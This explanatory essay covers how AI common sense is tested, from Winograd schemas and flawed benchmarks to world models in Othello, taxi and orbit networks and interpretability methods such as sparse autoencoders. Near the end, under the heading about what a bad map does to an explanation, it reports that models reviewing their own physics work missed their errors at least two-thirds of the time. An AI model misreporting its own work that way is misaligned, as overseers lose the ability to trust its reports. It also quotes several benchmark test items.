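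*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules for writing these pairs. Simple word meanings must not give the answer away. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails, because pills cannot be pregnant. Common word pairings must not give it away either, which rules out a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going fast. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picked the nearest noun would be right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so its expected score would be 50%.

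Writing good pairs was harder than expected. Ernest Davis wrote most of the original collection in the summer of 2010, at about three pairs an hour. The standard test has only 273 sentences, and 37 of them turned out to be solvable by word association after all. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Word association is enough to pick the roof, because people talk about repairing roofs much more than about repairing trees.

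For several years, computers did poorly on the test. Six programs entered a contest in 2016, and the best got 58% on a preliminary round of similar pronoun problems. In 2019, language models' scores on the test rose from 72.5% in May to 90.1% in November.

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that the models were exploiting flaws in the questions, so they built a larger, stricter test. Online workers wrote pairs of questions around randomly assigned topics so that they would not repeat themselves. Other workers checked the questions and rejected about a third.

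A program then looked for patterns that people had missed. It used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers, and trained 64 very simple classifiers on random selections of these lists. If the classifiers could usually pick a question's answer from the numbers alone, the program removed the question. It repeated this until few such questions were left. In one pair of questions it removed, William could only climb beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak (or strong). The negative word goes with the negative description, so a program can match them without knowing anything about climbing.

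The filter cut about 47,000 questions to 12,282, but it couldn't distinguish a classifier that succeeded through a shortcut from one that succeeded through real knowledge. The classifier's numbers came from a capable language model, which might have learned something real about the situation in a question. The filter would remove the question in either case.

The table gives the scores that Kocijan and colleagues collected, with GPT-4's from *WinoWhat* (2025). All of these models are now old.

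| | Winograd, 273 sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.1% (on 143 of the sentences) | 94% |
| RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande (2019) | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3, without special training (2020) | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| UNICORN, trained on WinoGrande and other tests (2021) | – | 91.3% |
| GPT-4, given a few examples (2023) | – | 87.5% |

WinoGrande remained difficult for AI systems for about two years. Kocijan and colleagues also found that many of its questions break the rules of the original Winograd schemas. One question says that a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the ___ were square, which gives the answer away. They also counted that 56% of the questions left after filtering had lost their paired question, a nearly identical one with the opposite answer. Without the pair, a program's guesses from superficial cues no longer had to cancel out.

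### What the models showed by passing

Several of the people who created and promoted the Winograd test concluded that it had failed to measure common sense, though they still thought it was natural for people and easy to score. Leora Morgenstern, one of them, told Communications of the ACM that they had expected a program to need common-sense reasoning to pass, but that "this is not the case."

In a 2011 email, Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that engineers would find clever ways to solve this narrow problem without addressing the general problem of understanding language. Ed Hovy also warned early on that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

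The designers come close to moving the goalposts. Morgenstern concedes that the statistics of text reflect "some part of the commonsense knowledge that exists", and it isn't obvious why knowledge from that source shouldn't count. Kocijan and colleagues have a better argument, that common sense has to work in more than one task. A person who knows that a large object won't fit in a small container can use this to interpret a pronoun, pack a suitcase or write a program for a robot that loads boxes. A model trained on thousands of pronoun questions may be able to use the fact only for pronouns. McCarthy had made the same demand of expert systems with his example of colliding objects and noise.

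They also cite Elazar and colleagues, who corrected for loose scoring, flawed questions and knowledge leaking from the training data, and found that existing language models scored significantly lower. But Elazar's team studied models trained specifically for the task, so their result doesn't explain GPT-3's 88.3%.

Charles Ortiz and others suggested in 2013 that programs should have to explain their answers, but the organisers decided against it because they had no clear way to score explanations. Researchers later built collections of right and wrong explanations for the same sentences, and found that models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right reason for it. When Kocijan and colleagues wrote, no system seemed to have overcome this. These results are also several years old, but they show why a correct answer is weak evidence that a machine could discuss it with somebody.

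Similarly, about a year into DARPA's four-year Machine Common Sense programme, some teams had already reached most of its goals on existing tests. Matt Turek, who ran the programme, credited the rapid improvement of language models but added, "That doesn't mean that they've learned common sense." He thought tasks that require new answers would be more informative than multiple choice, although they are hard to score in large numbers. The programme's other line of work drew on how infants learn by interacting with the world, which a written quiz can't test.

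### Tests full of mistakes

Winograd schemas are among the better tests of common sense. Davis's list of common-sense benchmarks had reached 157 when Kocijan and colleagues wrote their paper. In 2023 he surveyed more than 100 text-based benchmarks and found that poor questions were a widespread problem.

CommonsenseQA, one of the best-known tests of common sense, has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. *VarBench* (2024) lists 29 faulty ones. One asks what someone must do before they shop. The official answer is "get money", but the wrong answers include "have money" and "bring cash", so a person with plenty of common sense could easily get it wrong.

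The most thorough audit is of HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible of four endings to a short description. The right endings came from real texts, and the wrong ones from the first GPT model, whose writing was poor by today's standards. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had a newer language model check all 10,042 public test questions, and compared a sample of its judgements with people's. The model rated at least one wrong ending utterly implausible in 85.1% of the questions. One such ending was advice to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" for a car seat. In 8% of the questions, more than one ending was correct.

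The researchers then removed the description and showed the models only the endings. About 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. In one comparison, all ten models answered the same 18% of questions correctly without the description. This is a serious flaw in a test of common sense, but the descriptions did make some difference. Qwen 2.5, a model with 32 billion parameters, got about 84% right with the description and 62% without it, when guessing would give 25%. Its score measured some understanding of situations and a lot of skill at spotting bad writing.

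*BenchMarker* (2026) examined up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found faults in all of them. In SocialIQA, which tests social common sense, 23% of the questions had shortcuts. Removing badly written questions changed how the models ranked, but removing questions with shortcuts or ones that had already appeared online did not. The scores may still help compare models, but a lead of a point or two may reflect how well a model copes with badly written questions.

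The multiple-choice format is a large part of the problem, although better questions would help. A wrong option can give away the right one, and a model never has to produce its own answer. Kocijan and colleagues would prefer free answers to questions about long documents, or a conversation in which someone probes what the machine has understood. When they wrote, they could find almost no common-sense benchmarks that allowed free answers. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) adds that reasoning benchmarks lack consistent human scores to compare machines with.

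### Reasons that someone can check

Lenat and Marcus wanted an AI system to be able to give its reasons for an answer, and then the reasons behind those reasons, until it reached basic facts with known sources. Cyc could do this, but they argued that language models couldn't and were therefore unsuitable for work such as medical decisions.

The most interesting example Lenat and Marcus give is a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had records of patients' genomes and diseases, so they could calculate correlations between mutations and illnesses. Most of these correlations were noise. Cyc searched for a causal chain that might explain a given correlation, for instance from a mutation to a nearby gene, to its protein, and through several further steps to early osteoporosis. Such a chain often implied something else about the patients, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which made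 it useful because the researchers could test it against the records. Lenat and Marcus don't say how many chains passed this test.

They proposed combining the two kinds of system. Cyc could check a language model's claims and generate millions of obvious facts to train it on, while the language model could translate English into Cyc's logic. They had tested GPT-3's translation on a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. GPT-3 mistakenly represented the date as the thing touching the object, although its translation looked right at first glance.

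Lenat and Marcus supported their case with mistakes that ChatGPT made in 2023, such as a wrong answer about whether skateboard wheels need to be round. But language models kept improving. A later model may well get these questions right, and a critic who relies on such examples has to keep finding new ones. Winograd scores had already risen from chance to nearly human level in about three years, without anybody writing down facts about trophies and suitcases. Cyc has no comparable record on public tests. Lenat also ran the company that sold it, so outsiders had to trust the company's claims about much of its performance.

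*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), a paper by supporters of Cyc, argues that language models are still unstable and brittle. It also concedes that Cyc got a lukewarm reception outside the company that built it, possibly because it was a closed system.

Better scores show that models make fewer mistakes, but not how they reach their answers. A model can correctly say that square wheels make a bad skateboard without showing which facts produced the answer. It can write an explanation, but readers need other evidence that the explanation is faithful. Cyc's record of its reasoning is faithful because, like the rules MYCIN printed, it lists what the program used to reach its answer.

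Cyc's record of its reasoning isn't automatically a good explanation, though. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long and prints them in what Lenat and Marcus call "somewhat stilted" English, whereas most people want to hear one or two causes. Lenat and Marcus do say that an explanation should leave out what the user already knows.

### Whose common sense?

Tests of common sense depend on people agreeing on the answers. In one Winograd schema, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, but Charlie now acts as though it never happened, and the task is to decide which of them "he" refers to in "he is very hurt" (or "ungrateful"). Kocijan and colleagues point out that this schema may not work well in countries where college is nearly free. Whiting and Watts argued in 2024 that little of what people call common sense is universally shared.

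The human scores come from fairly narrow groups too. Davis tested volunteers from around New York University, and for one study he accepted only native English speakers. Other researchers tested students in San Diego or online workers. Their average scores on Winograd-style tests ranged from 86.5% to 96.1%. A model that scores 91% might therefore be above or below "human level", depending on which people took which test.

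Online workers wrote the triples in ATOMIC, and other online workers checked them. In Hwang and colleagues' comparison, three people judged each triple and the majority decided whether it was acceptable, so the result didn't show when one of them disagreed. The researchers also had to remove some ConceptNet triples because they described people in prejudiced ways. COMET learned from the same kind of material. When it generated the claim that a person who eats red meat "gets fat", the judges marked this as plausible, though many other people would object.

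Ellie Pavlick of Brown University told Communications of the ACM that it is hard to separate the associations people rely on in common sense from "ones that are just bad stereotypes". One set of adapted Winograd schemas tests for this by pairing occupations with pronouns that either fit or contradict the usual stereotype, although the pronoun's gender has no bearing on the right answer. Publicly available programs scored up to 21.1 points lower on the sentences that contradicted it. The programs relied on stereotypes about who does which job, which they learn from text because those stereotypes are often statistically correct.

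Cyc's contexts let developers record that a statement holds in one culture or according to one group, which is one way to handle disagreement. Somebody still has to decide which context a user belongs to. A language model is trained on text by people who disagree about many things, and it usually has only the conversation as evidence of which of their assumptions the user shares. If it infers the wrong assumptions, its explanation may leave out the step the user needed.

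## Is that knowledge about the world or only about text?

A language model can correctly answer that a trophy won't fit in a suitcase without having handled either object. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether its words refer to trophies and suitcases. Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of whether a network that learns from sequences of symbols builds a consistent world model of whatever produced them.

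### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. The words in a book mean something only to people who can read them, and he asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer. His example was a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, where every definition leads to more characters to look up. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes a version in which the person follows instructions for turning each input character into an output. Observers might find every output correct even though the person knows no Chinese.

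Harnad thought a machine could avoid this problem by connecting some of its symbols to perception. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he proposed that the machine first learn to tell its sensory inputs apart and sort them into categories. The names of these categories would be its basic vocabulary, which it could combine to form everything else. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad calls connecting words to perception direct grounding and learning them from descriptions indirect grounding.

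*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that his argument was about programs that manipulate symbols by rules. But *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that several authors have extended the problem to other kinds of representation, which would include the lists of numbers in a language model.

Bender and Koller (2020) made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and becomes good at predicting what each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in one person's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can reply convincingly with praise. Then a bear attacks her, and she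 asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them. They conclude that a system trained only on form (text with no connection to anything else) cannot learn meaning.

"Climbing towards NLU: On Meaning, Form, and Understanding in the Age of Data" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes an octopus that learns language only from intercepted messages and so cannot help someone facing a bear. Language models give sensible advice about bears because people have written plenty of it, so the story is a poor guide to what such systems can answer. The paper's claim that meaning cannot be learned from text alone could still be true, since an octopus that had read many bear manuals would still have no experience of bears.

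### Two replies

One reply is that text carries much of the structure of the world, because people write about real places and objects, so the relations between words partly follow the relations between things. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found a rough map of the world in the numbers that language models compute for place names. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) found that large models could learn from a few examples to connect compass directions with positions on a grid, and then use the directions on new grids.

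The relations among words don't by themselves determine what the words refer to, just as a street plan without names fits any town with the same layout. Some words have to be connected directly to things in the world. A few may be enough, since their relations to the other words then determine what the rest refer to. This is close to Harnad's own idea of indirect grounding.

The other reply is that many current models also learn from images, video or the results of actions, so "trained only on form" no longer describes them. This is true, but it doesn't show that this extra training data gives them a better world model.

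### A board learned from lists of moves

In the game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips the opponent's discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "A4". They gave it no rules and no information about the board, but it learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy.

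A network might predict legal moves by memorising which moves tend to follow others. To test this, the researchers trained small classifiers to read the state of each square from the network's activations, and the classifiers were wrong only 1.7% of the time. They then edited the activations to represent a different board, such as one with a disc flipped. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, even when no legal game could have produced it. The edits are the most convincing part of the experiment because they show that the board information affects the network's predictions, whereas classifiers can also detect information that doesn't affect the output.

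*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the board was easier to read as "mine" and "yours" than as black and white. That is a sensible way to store the board, because the legal moves depend on whose turn it is.

The network still lacks grounding in Harnad's sense. Nothing connects its representation of the board to wooden discs, and the same activations would work just as well for a different game with the same rules.

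### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did something similar with taxi rides in Manhattan. They wrote each ride as a list of the start, the destination and the compass direction of every move. The real map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers trained separate networks on the shortest routes, on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and on random wandering. The first network's routes were the shortest possible 97% of the time.

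The researchers doubt that legal moves are good evidence of a map. They give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

Two tests look further ahead. Suppose two rides to the same destination have reached the same corner by different routes. Any continuation that is legal for one is legal for the other, and the *compression* test checks whether the network treats the two rides alike. The *distinction* test takes two rides in different situations and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal for only one of them. A third test replaces some of the network's moves with random legal ones, much as detours would change a driver's route.

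| Network trained on | Compression | Distinction (share found) | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |
| *The true map* | *1.00* | *1.00* | *100%* | *100%* |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the networks' routes implied. The best-known map, from the network trained on random routes, is a tangle of streets that run in impossible directions and pass over other streets. Occasional errors could not explain the tangle, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

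Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-wandering network and found a very good map. They could reliably read the taxi's position at 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to a different corner, the network chose the right turn from there in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% for random edits.

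Beckmann and colleagues found that the network makes mistakes when its internal signal for the current position becomes too weak. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. Late in a long ride, the signal for the true position can weaken, and the network then outputs a turn that would be legal at a different intersection. The rides that produced the tangled map were unusually hard in this respect, with start and destination typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. When they artificially strengthened the position signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so the weak signal accounts for only part of the failure.

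The two networks trained on shortest routes did much worse in the reanalysis. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position at only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other. This is hard to reconcile with the original study, which recovered the position in over 90% of cases, though the newer figure counts every intersection equally and many may be rare on efficient routes. If the result holds, the network that gave the best directions had a poor internal map, and the famous tangled map came from a network with a good one.

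The training data plausibly explains this difference between the networks. Efficient routes contain little evidence about streets a sensible driver would avoid, while random routes cover them from every direction. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Human text has a similar gap because writers leave out the obvious.

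The network's design matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used a deeper network for the taxi task and found that depth helped a lot. It also trained the network to predict its own next internal state. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, this version had the most accurate record of which corners each street connects.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to tides and falling objects. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

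Researchers trained a neural network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. Their main test relied on the idea that a learner's assumptions show in how it generalises from a few examples. They retrained copies of the network on 100 tiny datasets, each based on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities used in Newton's laws. A network that relied on those quantities should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. The copies often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for different ones.

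They also retrained it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best matched the network's answers. For one sample of solar systems it found that F was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which is nonsense, and it found a different nonsensical formula for each of the other four samples. A simple method that had the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time, so the test was passable.

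Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the decision to give the network each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels instead of as a number. The network had to learn from scratch that label 3,500 is next to label 3,501. It never learned this well, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate gravity.

Liu and colleagues gave their own network real numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With these changes, the network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, in line with Kepler's description of orbits. It represented the force precisely only when they limited its input to the last two positions. Their task was also easier than the original because the sun's mass was always the same, so the network didn't have to learn how force depends on it.

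The version with the long memory, which fitted an ellipse to the orbit as Kepler did, made the better predictions. Training for accuracy would therefore favour fitting ellipses over learning the law of gravity, which is a problem for the view that accurate prediction leads to understanding.

### Are large recent models any better?

Nobody seems to have run the full taxi or orbit tests on the large commercial models of 2026. The main orbit test requires retraining the model many times, which Vafa and colleagues could not do with models whose owners keep the weights private.

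Both studies included small versions of their tests on older models. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle it was given but scored only 0.21 for compression, meaning that it often allowed different further statements after two sets of clues with the same implications. In the 2025 study, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each given a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining values. They mostly did badly, but they weren't told that the numbers were forces, so they may have known Newton's law and failed to see that it applied.

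The closest recent test is *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026), which gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro everyday descriptions of worlds with different physics. The models had to work out the rules, state them precisely, predict new cases and then review their own work. They passed 6 of 15 trials in a world where force produces speed instead of acceleration, 6 of 15 in a world that followed Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in the most complicated world, where several areas of physics were different.

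In the last world, the language models almost always got the direction of a change right but often got the amount wrong, because they used the formulas of real physics. They seem to have formed a partial model of that world but reverted to a more familiar one. The evidence is thin, since each world had only 15 trials and other language models did most of the marking. Zhang found that the markers were less reliable in some worlds than in others.

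### Learning from video and action

If text leaves out how objects behave, video might show it. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA 2 at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. The model learned by predicting an abstract summary of hidden parts of a video rather than the pixels themselves, because most pixels, such as those of leaves in the wind, are unpredictable and unimportant.

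The researchers then trained the model on less than 62 hours of robot video to also predict the effects of a robot's movements. To pick up a cup, the robot uses the model to predict the results of many possible movements, then chooses the movement whose result is closest to a picture of the goal. It picked up and placed objects in labs that were not in the training video, with success rates of roughly 65% to 80%. This modest skill connects the model's predictions to real objects in the way Harnad wanted.

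*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models expect objects to behave normally. Each test compares possible and impossible versions of a simulated scene. In an impossible version, an object might vanish behind a screen or pass through a wall. People were nearly perfect, while most models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. These included models that learn from video, so training on a million hours of video evidently did not guarantee the grasp of physical objects that infants develop within months.

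Combining video with language doesn't solve this by itself. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) showed models examples of objects that broke the usual laws of physics and asked them to predict what would happen next. Almost all did much worse than with normal physics, and what ability they had came largely from the language part of the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models with vision did poorly on basic spatial relations such as "left of" and "under". These models are all at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

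Some robot models now combine all of these sources. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on robot data, web pictures and spoken instructions, and the model tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from the same year, writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before it moves. Users can question this reasoning, but the robot's success at a task doesn't show that the written reasons are what led to its actions.

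### Games without instructions

A harder test is whether a system can build a world model of something unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small visual games with no instructions. Players must experiment to find out what the objects do and how to win, and, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), they can carry what they learn from one level to the next. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes earlier versions as fixed puzzles with a few worked examples.

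The score measures efficiency as well as success. *VISTA* (2026) explains that a system earns full credit for a level if it needs as many actions as a first-time human player, up to 115% if it needs fewer, partial credit if it needs more, and nothing if it doesn't finish. People can solve all the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its actions. It scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare GPT-6 Astra with other models. The gap between the two scores suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was keeping track of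 what had already happened.

The low scores in March may have understated what the models could work out. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level. A preview of the same model had scored 0.37% on the visual test. The text versions were not exact copies, because some of the puzzles are spatial, but the comparison suggests that much of the difficulty was in perceiving the grid.

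In October 2025, *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) reported that 517 people outperformed five leading models in all 43 of its small grid worlds. One difference was that people restarted the worlds more often, which is an easy way to repeat an experiment. Results like these go out of date quickly, so the same gap may not exist a year later.

### LeCun's claim

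Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In 2022 he proposed the approach that V-JEPA 2 follows, in which machines learn to predict what happens in the world, in an abstract form, and plan by comparing the predicted results of their actions.

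The taxi and orbit networks support part of his view, since both predicted sequences very well without learning what he would want them to learn. The models that reverted to ordinary physics in Zhang's invented worlds also support it.

Recent evidence on planning counts against his view. Earlier studies had found that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote new tasks and had a program check every solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, compared with 234 for the best specialised planning program, while GPT-3.5 had solved none. Gemini's performance dropped when the researchers replaced the meaningful words in the tasks, though it still competed with the planners. The drop suggests that it gets some help from knowing what the words normally mean.

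The ARC-AGI-3 scores are also hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems only repeat patterns from text. The newest systems do learn from much more than text, though, and LeCun could fairly call that a concession to him. His own approach also needs much more progress, given how poorly video models did on IntPhys 2. I think the evidence refutes the claim that language models can't plan or discover unfamiliar rules, but it doesn't settle whether they will reach human-level intelligence, or whether his kind of system would get there sooner.

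### What a bad map does to an explanation

Suppose a driver asks a navigation system why it turned north. If the system works like the network trained on shortest routes, a faithful answer might be that this turn usually follows the last four on trips to that destination. The driver would learn nothing useful for the next trip. An answer based on the real street map would be more helpful but unfaithful, because the system didn't use such a map. If the system did use a coherent map, the same answer could be both faithful and useful.

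A system without a coherent world model is also harder to correct. If a system plans every route from one map, telling it that a street is closed changes all the routes that used the street. If it relies on many separate rules of thumb, correcting one route may leave the same mistake in another. The orbit network would be even harder to correct, because its answers followed a different formula in each sample and there was no single law to fix.

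The right correction also depends on the kind of mistake. The random-wandering network had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position, so the right correction was to supply its location. A passenger who saw only the impossible turn would probably think the map was wrong and try to correct it.

Asking the system to find its own error is unreliable. In Zhang's experiment, the models reviewed their own reasoning after each trial. When there was an error, they reported none at least two-thirds of the time.

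## Can what a model knows be read from its internal states?

Models often fail to detect their own mistakes, so people need a way to inspect their internal states. The classifiers in the Othello and taxi experiments worked because researchers already had the right answers to train them on. Nobody has a complete list of what a large language model represents, so researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how networks compute their outputs, also want methods that find concepts they hadn't thought to look for.

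### Why one neuron rarely means one thing

Researchers began with single neurons, the small calculating units of a network, hoping to find one for each concept. Instead they found neurons such as one in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. On its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic describes *polysemanticity* as the puzzling way networks seem to pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron.

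The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network must represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. In this made-up example, two neurons hold three concepts.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat reading | Chair reading | Bread reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
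| Chair | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Bread | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and chair | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The cat reading comes from multiplying each neuron's value by its entry in the cat row and adding the results. If negative readings count as zero, a concept that appears alone has a reading of 1 and the other two have readings of 0. But someone who looks only at neuron 1 and finds −0.5 can't tell a chair from bread. When a cat and a chair appear together, both readings fall to 0.5, so the scheme works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. A real language model has thousands of neurons in a layer, which leaves room for many more patterns with much less interference.

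### Splitting activations into features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that tries to recover these patterns without a list of concepts. It takes h, the list of activations at one point in the model, and calculates a strength for each of a large number of *features*. It then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the pattern for one feature, and fᵢ is that feature's strength. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

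‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on feature strengths, which keeps most of them at zero for any given input. If λ is 0.01, a version with an error of 0.10 and strengths that total 5 has a loss of 0.15. A more accurate version, with an error of 0.04 but strengths that total 20, has a loss of 0.24, so training moves toward the first. The patterns in D also need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and enlarging the patterns.

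The features depend on this trade-off as well as on the model. Changing λ or the number of features produces a different set. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* notes that teams who mapped the same model reported different results. The rebuilt activations are also never perfect, and whatever the features miss stays unexplained.

### From Dallas to Austin

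A list of active features shows which concepts are present, but not how the model gets from one to the next. *Circuit tracing* is a method for finding these connections. Researchers build a stand-in for the model in which features replace part of the original calculation. For one prompt, they estimate how much each active feature raises or lowers the activity of later features and the score of the output word. They drop the weak links and draw the rest as an *attribution graph*.

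The best-known example comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It might have done this by simply associating Dallas with Austin, since the two names often appear together. The graph shows something closer to reasoning:

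1. "Dallas" activates features for Texas.
2. "Capital" activates features that push the model towards naming a capital.
3. Together, these activate features that push it towards the word "Austin".

The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and added California features taken from a similar prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the graph alone, because a model that relied only on the association between Dallas and Austin should not have switched to California's capital.

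The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used that association as well as the two steps through Texas. If a user asked why it said Austin, "because Dallas is in Texas" would be a good and mostly faithful answer, but it would leave out the direct link. The graph doesn't show whether models explain themselves this faithfully.

Geography also suits the method unusually well because people already know what the middle step should be. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, people had to group the features and decide that one group meant "Texas".

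### Who names the features?

A sparse autoencoder numbers its features but doesn't label them. To label a feature, someone has to look at the passages that activate it most strongly and decide what they have in common. A large model can have millions of features, so another language model usually does the labeling. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide interpreting a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, describing the parts and checking the descriptions.

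Describing a feature takes common-sense knowledge. If a feature responds to passages about Houston, cattle ranches and the Alamo, the labelling model can describe it as "Texas" because it has learned to associate all three with Texas. The feature's numbers don't contain the word. The label therefore reflects both the studied model's behaviour and the labelling model's learned associations, and a reader can't easily separate the two.

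Researchers usually test a label by prediction, a method that OpenAI used in 2023 to label neurons. A language model sees only the label and some new passages, and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each. A program then compares the predictions with the real values. Suppose the label is "snow":

| Passage mentions | Predicted from the label | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Snow on a path | 9 | 9 |
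| A ski lift opening | 2 | 8 |
| A white tablecloth | 0 | 0 |
| A snow leopard in a zoo | 8 | 1 |

The correlation is only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The label "winter weather and sports" would score much higher. But the result depends on the choice of passages, and if the test had used only the ones about the path and the tablecloth, the label "snow" would have looked perfect.

Many labels fail because the passages that activate a feature most strongly are often its clearest examples, while the text that activates it weakly can fit the label much less well. In 2023, researchers found a feature for "God" in a small language model with 512 neurons. Closer inspection showed that such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text or, as Astral Codex Ten puts it, to text with no logical connection to God.

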